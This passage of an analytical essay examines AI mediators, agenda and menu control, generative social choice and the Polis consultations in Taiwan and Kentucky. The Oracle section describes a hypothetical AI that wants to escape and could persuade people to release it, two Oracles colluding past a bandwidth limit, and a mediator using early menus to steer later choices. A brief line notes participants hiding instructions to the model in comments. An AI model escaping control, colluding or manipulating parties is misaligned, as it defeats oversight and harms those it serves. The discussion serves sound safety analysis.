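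Tests of AutoMed's successor suggest that presentation matters too. In *Bridging the Gap*, Lin, Gev and Kraus had 130 people negotiate a quarrel between neighbours by video call. In the full version of the new mediator, called AniMed*, a talking avatar filled the screen whenever it had a proposal, so that nobody could ignore it. It added a stock message saying that the parties could score higher by making the suggested trade. Both sides got better results with AniMed* than with no mediator, with AutoMed, or with a version of the new mediator that showed its proposals as plain text.

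The evidence is thin, with only about 13 pairs per condition. But if an avatar can make people take up a proposal they would pass over in plain text, an operator could use one to promote the proposal it prefers, and a rule about what the mediator may say would not cover this.

It is also unclear how the AI's options compare in quality with a professional's. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, 106 observers read AI and novice interventions in the same jersey dispute and preferred the AI's by two to one. In a second study with human mediators, parties did better when their novice acted more like an AI would have. Novices are a weak standard of comparison in both studies, because most have never been taught to look for trades.

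### Mediators that ask and don't propose

A designer could also limit the mediator to asking questions, so that it never suggests an outcome. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built such a system for pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party before the two sides meet. Many mediators skip this step for lack of time.

The system runs four modules in a fixed order, all using GPT-4o. One estimates the person's priorities and mood. Another holds the conversation in eight phases, which begin with building rapport, move through priorities and the other side's point of view, and end with a closing. A critic module checks each message before the person sees it, and the last module writes a report for the human mediator. The prompt instructs the system only to ask questions and not to offer solutions.

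In the first of two experiments, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional flatmates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI's estimates of the students' preferences had an average error about a third smaller than the professionals' estimates.

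36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed something the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI entrenched people in their positions. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, but the AI may have made a settlement less likely by being agreeable, even though it had no particular settlement to promote and was told not to suggest one.

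For a second experiment with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus instructed the system to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and they made the critic stricter. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. Students' confidence in their own negotiating now rose significantly, which it had not with the first version, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The published results don't show whether the entrenchment also disappeared.

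The system also broke its own rules. In Bergen and Kraus's sample conversation, a student doesn't want to dust or vacuum, and the AI advises pairing that objection with a chore the student is willing to do. When the student worries about seeming lazy, the AI recommends raising the worry openly. Both replies are sensible advice, but neither is a question. The critic checked messages for length, repetition and number of questions, but its listed grounds for rejection did not include offering a solution. A designer who wants to ban proposals probably needs to check for them separately.

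No negotiation followed either experiment, so nobody knows whether the preparation led to more agreements or better ones. The system also can't find trades, because it talks to only one party and has no information about the other's priorities. In the jersey dispute, it could have helped the seller realise that the bad review mattered a great deal, but not that the buyer would give it up for little in return. Someone who has heard both sides still has to compare their priorities and find the trade.

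Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model write its own rules for facilitating three-person conversations, based on hundreds of earlier ones. The rules favour asking one person a focused question over suggesting particular numbers, which might anchor the group. In live tests, participants reported less friction than earlier groups had with a facilitator that followed prompts written by experts. When asked to divide a sum of money, 76.8% of groups agreed on a valid division, compared with 84.6% of the earlier groups. That gap could be due to chance (p = .11), but avoiding specific numbers could also have made agreement less likely. The new facilitator also spoke roughly a quarter less often, so it is hard to attribute either result to the questions.

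### Adding legal sources

Other designs let the mediator bring in evidence. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentMediation, a simulation in which language models play the mediator and the parties. The disputes come from 330 real civil cases in a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator hears both sides, receives the established facts, and drafts a proposal that lists the points of contention, the relevant law and a solution. The parties then bargain over the proposal.

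Chen and colleagues compared AI mediators that could search a legal database with ones that relied on what the model already knew. They measured what share of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for each case appeared in the mediator's proposal. For the model they used in most of their experiments, the share was 30% without the database and 36% with ten search results. Weaker models gained more, and one went from 3% to 17%.

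Access to sources helped, but even the best mediators missed nearly two thirds of the relevant law. The measure also does not count provisions that a mediator cites wrongly or that are irrelevant to the case. Omissions are a serious weakness for a mediator under a cited-evidence rule, because a party may assume that a list of real statutes is complete. If the missing provisions mostly favoured one side, the list would steer the parties even though every item on it was accurate.

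Chen and colleagues did not report whether mediators with the database settled more disputes, so the comparison does not show whether the database improves mediation. They did report settlement rates for other changes, including changes to the parties' attitudes. In the standard version, which assigned no particular attitude, all parties accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases. This fell to 11% when every party was instructed to compete and rose to 97% when every party was instructed to accommodate the others. Satisfaction was slightly lower among the accommodating parties than in the standard version, so a high settlement rate can include people who gave in.

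Simulated parties are a weak guide to how real ones would respond to legal evidence. A model playing a stubborn landlord may concede more readily than a real landlord would when shown a well-cited statute. Legal experts compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions that other experts had written for the same cases and saw no difference on most points, but those versions were also reconstructions, because the real sessions were confidential.

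### Advice that people can change or ignore

A mediator's proposal has no effect unless the parties accept it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using AI assistants that each helped a single player rather than mediators. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. A player would propose a swap, and the other two could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of assistant, and could choose at every turn whether to use it. The adviser recommended a move and gave its reasons. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. The same model powered all three.

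In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Groups with access to the adviser reached about 54%, those with the coach about 56%, and those with the delegate about 62%. Even the delegate's improvement is uncertain, because its p-value rises from .03 to .10 after correction for testing three assistants. Zhu and colleagues also did not report a direct test of the delegate against the adviser.

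Their explanation is plausible, though. People tend to propose cautious, equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip, while the delegate proposed larger and more lopsided trades. Recipients gained clearly more from these offers, and proposers gained slightly less on average, a concession that helped get the offers accepted. Players who didn't use the delegate also seemed to benefit, because they received better offers from those who did. The adviser could recommend the same kind of trade, but players sent its offers unchanged only about 71% of the time. When the coach commented on an offer, players kept their original version about 70% of the time.

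The adviser could give a short written rationale, but this didn't noticeably raise the group's gains. A persuasive conversation is very different from this, so a mediator that could argue back and forth might do better. Still, the result suggests that permission to argue does not determine whether an assistant is useful. The delegate did best because nobody could edit its proposals, and a mediator by definition cannot stop the parties from changing what it proposes.

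When asked which assistant they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser and 19% picked the delegate. Several said they liked to stay in control. Staying in control probably made them miss some good trades, but it would also let them reject a trade that served the interests of whoever ran the assistant rather than their own, if they could recognize it.

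## Menus of options and the power to choose what is on them

A party can refuse any settlement on a mediator's menu but usually can't tell what the mediator left off. Take the average weights from the jersey dispute again, and suppose both reviews are removed and both sides apologise, so only the refund is left to settle.

| Refund | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
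| Partial | 57.5 | 64.85 | 122.35 |
| None | 29 | 84.3 | 113.3 |

All three settlements beat walking away, which scores zero for both sides, and all three are Pareto efficient, meaning that neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A mediator can, without arguing or lying, give the buyer nearly twice the seller's points by showing only the full refund, or give the seller nearly three times the buyer's by showing only the last row. The score sheet allows 48 settlements, of which seven are efficient, so any menu of three leaves out at least four efficient ones.

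The AI mediator in that experiment may have done something like this on a smaller scale. Hale and Gratch reproduce a second message like the two-package one described earlier, and in both the buyer had to pay the return postage to get a full refund. A buyer who really had received the wrong jersey would expect the seller to pay, so the packages favored the seller on a disputed point. Two messages could easily be a coincidence, but a buyer busy choosing between A and B may not notice the postage.

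### One proposal, or a series of votes

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the shortest possible menu, a single option. An official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set at a fall-back level, usually fixed by law, such as zero or last year's budget. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The official can get almost $200 approved if the fall-back is zero, but only about $120 if it is $80.

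By the same logic, a mediator has the most power over people with the worst alternatives. A seller who gets nothing if the negotiation fails might accept any row of the table, while one who expects to win in court would refuse the first row.

When a group votes on several options in turn, whoever sets the agenda also controls the sequence. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe how they used this power in their own flying club. The club was to meet once and choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine broke the decision into a series of votes, and the club chose the fleet they wanted.

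The club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory committees whose members earned different amounts depending on the group's choice. Different agendas for the same options led to different choices, mostly the ones their model predicted. They concluded that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control the decision, though they didn't yet know how wide a range of cases this applied to.

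In theory, an agenda setter can steer voters to a very wide range of outcomes. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers voters who decide by majority on at least two matters at once, such as spending on roads and on schools. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. McKelvey proved that unless some option is unbeatable, a series of proposals can lead from any option to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. An unbeatable option is rare because it requires the voters' ideals to be almost perfectly balanced around one point. An agenda setter can exploit the theorem only if they know everyone's preferences and the voters back whichever option they prefer in each vote without thinking about the next one.

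In one such series, Ann, Ben and Cal are dividing $300. They start with $100 each, and Ann then makes the first three proposals in the table.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $100 | $100 | |
| 1 | $150 | $150 | $0 | Ann, Ben |
| 2 | $200 | $0 | $100 | Ann, Cal |
| 3 | $290 | $10 | $0 | Ann, Ben |
| 4 | $0 | $20 | $10 | Ben, Cal |

Ann fairly wins three votes and ends up with $290. The fourth proposal, which throws away $270, would also pass and leave all three worse off than at the start. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the theorem well beyond preferences based on distance. The theorem holds whenever preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide, even over a small region. Under these conditions, too, an agenda can lead to outcomes that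 every voter likes less than some alternative.

Ben could have protected himself by voting against the first proposal, if he had seen where it would lead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reviews a literature in which an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial power over voters who don't look ahead and much less over those who do. But that literature allowed only one type of agenda, and the setter regains influence over voters who look ahead once the model includes the other types that legislatures use. Feld, Grofman and Miller found a different limit in *Limits on Agenda Control*. A setter can move a series of votes toward the centre of the voters' ideal outcomes much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

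These results apply more to AI systems that help groups decide by majority than to disputes between two parties. If both parties must consent to every change, no series of proposals can leave either worse off than before, and the mediator's power is in choosing which improvements to propose. Holding a single election over all the options, as the Habermas Machine does in simulation with its drafts, also prevents the mediator from setting the order of votes, but the mediator can still decide which options to include.

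### Order, defaults and decoys

A mediator can also influence a choice by how it lays out the menu, for example by putting its preferred option first, since a tired party may not read the rest. But people in a dispute know a good deal about their options, so the order may matter less to them than to someone choosing between unfamiliar ones.

A default is an option that takes effect if people do nothing. Parties normally have to actively accept a settlement, so a mediator has little room to set defaults for the agreement as a whole, but it has more room in the details. For example, if every package makes the buyer pay the postage unless someone objects, a buyer who is thinking about the refund may never object.

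A decoy is an option that hardly anyone would choose but that makes a similar one look better. A mediator could steer the seller toward giving a full refund in return for the removal of the bad review by adding a package with a full refund and the review left up. The first package then looks like a good deal for the seller by comparison.

It is uncertain how much such devices would sway people in a real dispute. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, so published estimates of such effects are probably too high. The small experiment with a talking avatar gives some reason to think presentation matters in mediation, but it didn't test order, defaults or decoys. A careful party can still compare everything on the menu, whatever its layout, but no one can choose an omitted option unless somebody thinks of it independently.

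### Picking from a list that someone else wrote

Safety researchers have proposed limiting AI systems much more dangerous than a mediator to short lists of answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. For the worst case, they assume that the Oracle is extremely intelligent and wants to escape, and that some message would get people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. People might check each answer, or allow only messages shorter than the shortest one they think could do harm.

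A mediator on this plan would choose from settlements that people had written. If it picks three out of 100, there are 161,700 possible menus, and its choice conveys

log₂(161,700) ≈ 17.3 bits

of information. That is less than four random letters, while a 200-word message in ordinary English contains roughly a thousand bits. If the mediator also chooses the order, it gets another 2.6 bits. There is no room in so little information for flattery, threats or a clever argument.

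But the number of bits does not limit how important the choice is. Choosing between two draft peace treaties takes one bit. The calculation also assumes that someone else wrote the list. A mediator that writes its own three options can convey as much through them as through free text.

Armstrong and O'Rourke set conditions that would be hard for a mediator to meet. One is that the Oracle should maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it also maximized later rewards, it might give a series of answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits, but people trust messages of only five. Two Oracles asked for half of the answer each could collude, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. A mediator usually offers several menus in one dispute, and if its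 developers train it on whether the dispute settles, it has an incentive to use the early menus to prepare people for the later ones. For example, it could start with extreme options to make its preferred one look moderate.

They also warn against questions where answering can make an unlikely outcome likely, since the Oracle then determines the outcome it is supposed to describe. Proposing settlements is a clear example, because a deal nobody had considered may become likely once a mediator suggests it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this problem performativity and treats it as a basic difficulty for oracles.

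Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual Oracle", avoids the problem for forecasts. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the Oracle's answer from everyone and later rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people see the answer but the Oracle gets no reward. They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which depended partly on any published forecast. The network learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because they changed the profits. A mediator might use this method to estimate what a court would award, but not to propose settlements, because the parties can't accept a proposal they haven't seen.

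### Menus that have to represent the group

A list of options written in advance won't include a compromise that nobody has thought of. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues let a language model write the options, which are statements of opinion, but require the menu as a whole to represent the group. That requirement comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

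The method uses two kinds of query to the model. A discriminative query predicts how highly a person would rate a statement. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the whole group, the statement has to suit even the least satisfied member. If r is smaller, the statement can suit r people very well regardless of how the others would rate it.

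Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements. The process searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on, until the slate has five statements, each representing 20 people.

Fish and colleagues call the resulting guarantee balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate the same statement at, say, "excellently" or better, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at least that highly. This applies to any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

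To prove this, suppose 20 people did have such a complaint. Before the first round that set one of them aside, all 20 were in the pool, so there was a statement that at least 20 people in the pool rated "excellently" or better. The generative query finds the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so at least 20 people must also have rated the statement it produced "excellently" or better, including all 20 who were set aside in that round. At least one of those set aside belongs to the complaining group, which contradicts the complaint.

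The equal blocks stop a mediator from giving one side more than its share of the statements. Suppose two thirds of a group hold one view and one third the opposite view. A slate of three could have one statement for the majority and two near-identical ones for the minority, and everyone would still have a statement they like. An older condition, justified representation, permits this slate, but the balanced version rules it out because each statement can represent only a third of the group, so the majority needs two.

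Generative queries have to cover the views of everyone still in the pool, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers at most an eighth of the participants, some sets of preferences would require an exponential number of queries. These cases are contrived, with a vast number of statements that each appeal to one small, arbitrary set of people. If preferences are more orderly, random samples are enough. Their size depends on the length of the slate and the complexity of the preferences but not on the number of participants, so the method could then work for a whole country.

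### What people thought of the slate

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy, with GPT-4o answering the queries. They surveyed 100 US residents, who described their views at length and rated five example statements. To test the model's predictions, they hid one of a person's ratings and had the model predict it from the rest. The average error was 0.93 on a seven-level scale, and when two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

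Writing the statements was harder because GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree with each other. A clustering algorithm grouped the people instead, and GPT-4o only wrote a statement for each cluster. The process then kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

The final slate had three pro-choice statements, one pro-life statement, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents rated all five. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement in whatever way gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 rated their assigned statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

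For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all of the original responses and asked it for five statements. The same 100 people rated these, and 78 felt excellently or exceptionally represented. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the model's ability to summarise opinions, with perhaps a small improvement from the more elaborate process. That process is still worth having for protection against a biased model, but this comparison didn't test that protection.

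The slate also describes opinions but does not decide between them. If people chose one of the five statements by simple vote, the pro-choice side could split its votes among three statements and lose to one with less support than the pro-choice side has in total.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Groups smaller than the threshold have no claim to a place on the slate. In the second survey, five people gave the top rating to a statement from the comparison slate that would have banned abortion in all cases, and rated their assigned statement lower. The guarantee did not cover them, because a slate of five protects only groups of 20 or more. With a slate of three, the threshold would be a third of the participants, so whoever sets the length of the slate also decides how large a minority must be to be protected. Even a large enough group has a limited claim, because the guarantee is satisfied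 if a single member gets a good enough statement.

With only two parties, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. When a mediator proposes a single settlement, the buyer and seller have a complaint only if another settlement would give both of them more points than either gets from the proposed one. That isn't true of any of the three settlements in the table at the start of this section, so all three meet the guarantee. The process itself would choose the settlement that gives the worse-off side the most points, which is a full refund with the seller's review left up (70 points for the buyer and 61.1 for the seller). But a mediator could meet the guarantee without using that process, and could therefore still choose who gets the gains.

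The proof also assumes that the model answers perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, worked out what happens when the answers contain errors. They let β be the largest error in any predicted rating and δ the most a generated statement's ratings can fall short. The statement may also win only a fraction γ of the supporters it could have had and effectively use only a fraction μ of the words allowed. The guarantee then rules out complaints only from groups at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size whose members would all gain more than 2β + δ levels.

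Suppose predictions can be off by one level and the generated statements win 80% of the possible supporters, with no other errors. A group then has to be 25% larger than before, and its members have to be more than two levels worse off than they could be. If even one prediction could be off by three levels, 2β is six, the full width of a seven-level scale, and the guarantee excludes nothing. The average error in the abortion study was 0.93, so a few errors of three levels are quite likely. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings, but in simulations the slates were much better than the worst case.

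The follow-up also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a view held by 90% of people gets about 90% of the words. Boehmer and colleagues tested this version on patients' reviews of drugs and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods on predicted satisfaction in every case. They also checked its slates against 100 alternative statements per data set. Some group would have had a valid complaint based on 5% to 19% of the alternatives, fewer than with the simpler methods.

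A second predictor, rather than people, rated these slates. It was also built on GPT-4o but used a different prompt. Its predictions correlated only weakly with those of the predictor that built the slates, although both estimated the same people's opinions, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. Comparing the two also wouldn't reveal any bias that both inherited from GPT-4o.

The most serious gap for a mediator is probably the options that the model never writes. In the proof, the generative query searches every possible statement, but in practice the model writes a limited number of drafts and the predictor picks the best. An operator could keep a compromise off the menu by instructing the model not to write it, and the rest of the process would still run as designed. Participants could also tamper with the process by hiding instructions to the model in their comments, a risk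 that Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Simpler checks

Letting the parties add options is the most direct protection against omissions. Fish and colleagues suggest a version of this for important decisions, in which participants vote on each other's statements as well as the model's slate. The group adopts the slate only if no participant's statement gives enough people a valid complaint against it. However badly the model behaves, the result is no worse than an ordinary vote on what people wrote themselves.

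Letting the parties add options works only if somebody thinks of the missing one. In a large group someone often will, but two angry people may not, and much of a mediator's job is to find trades that the parties have missed. The parties may also dislike an option because the other side added it. A mediator could reduce this problem by listing everyone's options together without names, though in a dispute between two people, each can usually guess who wrote what.

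Putting the options in random order is easy and removes the advantage of being listed first. It also helps when a group votes on options one after another. The order may still affect the result, but nobody can choose the order to get a particular result.

A published selection rule prevents the mediator from choosing a different standard for each case. For the jersey dispute, at least three rules sound fair:

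| Rule | Settlement (both sides apologise) | Buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Full refund, both reviews removed | 86 / 45.4 |
| Best result for the worse-off side | Full refund, only the buyer's review removed | 70 / 61.1 |
| Smallest gap between efficient settlements' scores | Partial refund, both reviews removed | 57.5 / 64.85 |

Whoever writes the rule can still favour buyers or sellers as a group, but both sides can see the rule before they agree to it. In a dispute this small, the mediator could also show all seven efficient settlements and let the parties choose.

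Any rule that relies on the parties' own weights gives them a reason to lie, and publishing the rule makes lying easier. Under the highest-total rule, a seller who guessed the buyer's weights could claim to put 60 points on the refund, 15 on the buyer's review and 17 on its own review. Each figure is slightly above the buyer's, so the seller would win all three issues, and the buyer would get only the apology, worth 13 points. Honest weights can also mislead. When Hale and Gratch asked people to divide their points again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (.58), so parties should be able to revise their weights before the mediator draws up the final menu.

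## Polis and maps of where people stand

A mediator that writes the list of options can always leave some out. In the original version of Polis, an open-source tool for consulting large groups, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The system writes no text of its own and uses the votes to draw a map of who agrees with whom.

### From votes to a map

The organiser, or convener, opens a conversation with a question and some initial statements. Participants vote on these and add their own. According to *Polis*, an introduction from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, each statement has fewer than 140 characters and goes out semi-randomly to other participants, who can agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes most opportunities to quarrel.

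Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, counting agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A table with a hundred columns has too many dimensions to plot directly, so Polis uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most. These become the axes of a flat map, on which people who vote alike end up close together.

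The software then sorts the people on the map into opinion groups by k-means clustering. It places several centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and picks one of the results. It then lists the statements that set each group apart and those that all groups support. It repeats the whole calculation as new votes arrive.

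*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the records of 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The median first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes, and only 8.5% of participants returned for a second visit.

### A score that one group can hold down

If Polis simply counted votes, a large group could decide by itself what counted as common ground. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines a score meant to prevent this. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

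score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × …

Here A is the number of people in a group who agreed, and V is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone votes and keep the first two or three votes from pushing it to an extreme.

Suppose a conversation has one group of 900 people and one of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Overall support | Score |
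|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favourite | 855 agree (95%) | 20 agree (20%) | 87.5% | 856/902 × 21/102 ≈ 0.20 |
| Shared favourite | 675 agree (75%) | 75 agree (75%) | 75% | 676/902 × 76/102 ≈ 0.56 |

The shared favourite has 125 fewer supporters but scores almost three times as high. (Community Notes, which adds context to social media posts, also rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.)

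The score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups, as the Computational Democracy Project itself warns. Suppose the same 1,000 people had cast the same votes, but the software had split them over some other issue into two groups of 500, with half of the minority in each. The majority favourite would now score about 0.76 and the shared favourite still about 0.56.

A statement's score also doesn't measure joint gain. In the jersey dispute, sellers would vote down "the seller should give a full refund" and buyers would vote down "the buyer should remove the review". Both statements would score badly, though a deal combining them would leave both sides better off. Polis can identify that deal only if somebody thinks of it and writes it as a single statement.

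People may also feel better represented when statements are chosen in another way. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was vTaiwan's consultation on Uber in the summer of 2015. Volunteer programmers had set up vTaiwan to bring citizens and officials together on new laws. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* (2016), Taiwan's government agreed on 23 May 2016 to ratify the consultation's points of consensus.

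vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the consultation page, asked whether UberX, which used private cars, should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental firms. It also told participants that the purpose was to find diverse groups and shared opinions rather than to count heads. Shareable puts the number of participants at 3,000 over four weeks. In late August, officials from the transport ministry discussed the issue at a public meeting, and in the transcript at archive.tw (2015) one of them says that listening was part of the reason for coming.

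One statement, that the government should make the taxi industry improve until its service is as good as Uber's, reportedly had 95% support across all groups. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a page of notes quoting an essay by Paula Berman, gives the statement's text. Few passengers would object to better taxis, and the statement doesn't address whether UberX drivers should need the same licences as taxi drivers. Statements that avoid the main dispute have an advantage under any score that rewards agreement across groups.

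Some rules did change. From July 2016 taxis no longer had to be yellow, and the government allowed app-based operators at the expensive end of the market if they didn't undercut existing services. But the conflict with Uber continued. Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reports that in December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about $780,000.

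There is good evidence that people took part, some evidence that they agreed on a few points, and a plausible link to modest changes in the taxi rules. Nobody can say whether the ministry would have made those changes anyway. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* notes that the government can also refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan.

vTaiwan later added a stage in which people talk to each other. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how its moderators take the statements that divided the groups on the map, invite people from different groups to explain their reasons, and then have everyone vote again. Polis found five groups in vTaiwan's consultation on regulating AI, but the reasons came out only in discussion.

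### A million votes in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to more than 230,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025 it used Polis to ask residents what they wanted the area to become. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the results, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's meetings in person, according to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*.

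This is impressive evidence of participation. About 5% of the county took part, if each participant was a different resident. Polis normally recognises people only by a browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop may count twice. Volunteers recruited people in places such as soup kitchens, rural diners and the queue at the vehicle licensing office. But the project stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how closely the participants resembled the county.

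The results on agreement should be interpreted more cautiously. Woodruff and Carlson, in *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, report 80% agreement on over half of the proposals. But people using Polis agree with most of what they see. In Gelauff's collection, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Most of the Bowling Green ideas were also wishes that didn't mention trade-offs. A resident can vote for both more farmland and more houses without saying which to prioritize, and Woodruff and Carlson note that some of the priorities conflict.

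The average participant voted on about 131 of the 3,940 ideas, or roughly 3%. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) lists five ideas that nobody opposed, each with 28 to 58 votes in favour. Even if an idea's voters were a random sample of residents, 28 votes to none would be compatible with about one resident in ten opposing it.

Policy has moved more slowly. Volunteer groups of local leaders combined the results with their own ideas, and the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) turned their reports into nine priorities, ranging from early childhood education to a common story about the region, so it is hard to say how much of any priority came from the votes. The effect is clearer for the riverfront redevelopment, which had over 80% support. The county was planning it before the consultation, but the vote seems to have sped it up, and the county is now exploring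 an amphitheatre there because of the feedback.

The Warren County Planning Commission expects a new land-use plan by the end of 2027, after another round of meetings and surveys (*Summer 2026 Newsletter*, 2026). The plan will have to deal with the conflict between farms and houses, and residents will be able to compare it with what they voted for.

### Who can still steer the map

The software has no built-in position on Uber or the riverfront, but the people who write its code and run its conversations make choices that affect the outcome.

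The convener's opening statements, called seeds, set the initial topics of the conversation. If 20 seeds concern the price of a taxi ride and none concern drivers' working hours, the map will probably divide people by their views on price. In Gelauff's collection, the median convener wrote 23 seeds, and in 61% of conversations the convener also added statements after voting had begun. A majority agreed with 70% of seeds, compared with 84% of participants' own statements, so conveners don't seem to use seeds mainly to create an appearance of consensus. A few provocative seeds could, however, make a group look more divided.

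Polis also decides which statement each person sees next. Gelauff worked out the rule from the source code. Each statement gets a priority, and the higher its priority, the more likely it is to come up:

priority = [(1 − p)(E + 1) a (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement so far, p is the share of those votes that are passes, and a is the share that agree. Both shares are smoothed in the same way as the consensus score. E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map, so it is larger for statements that divide the groups. The last term gives a new statement a boost that halves with every five votes it receives.

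This rule strongly favours agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has supported is 121 times as likely to appear as an equally divisive one that everyone has rejected. After 30 votes, it is 961 times as likely. If the first five people all pass on a statement, it becomes nearly 500 times less likely to appear than a new statement with the same E. A clumsily worded idea may therefore rarely be shown again, and unpopular views become hard to find.

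The rule has not always applied. Every statement had the same chance of being shown until January 2018, and a bug restored equal chances from March 2025 to July 2026. The Bowling Green consultation closed in the month the bug began. Gelauff could find the bug because the code is open. But the exported data don't record which statements each participant saw, so it could be hard to catch a convener who ran a private copy with different rules. Agora, a newer platform modelled on Polis, lets participants choose which statements to vote on.

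Moderation gives conveners more direct control. In about half of the conversations, participants' statements appeared only after the convener approved them, while in the rest they appeared at once and the convener could remove them. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though a few large conversations account for much of that. Participants aren't told when their statements are rejected, and the map leaves out any votes already cast on those statements.

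Some evidence suggests that conveners use this power fairly. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations. People had passed on the rejected ones more often but had not disagreed with them significantly more, which we would expect if conveners were mostly removing confusing or irrelevant statements. The comparison can't cover statements that conveners rejected before anyone voted. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reported about 5,500 submissions in Bowling Green a week before the end, but the county's final count was 3,940 unique ideas. Duplicates may explain much of the difference.

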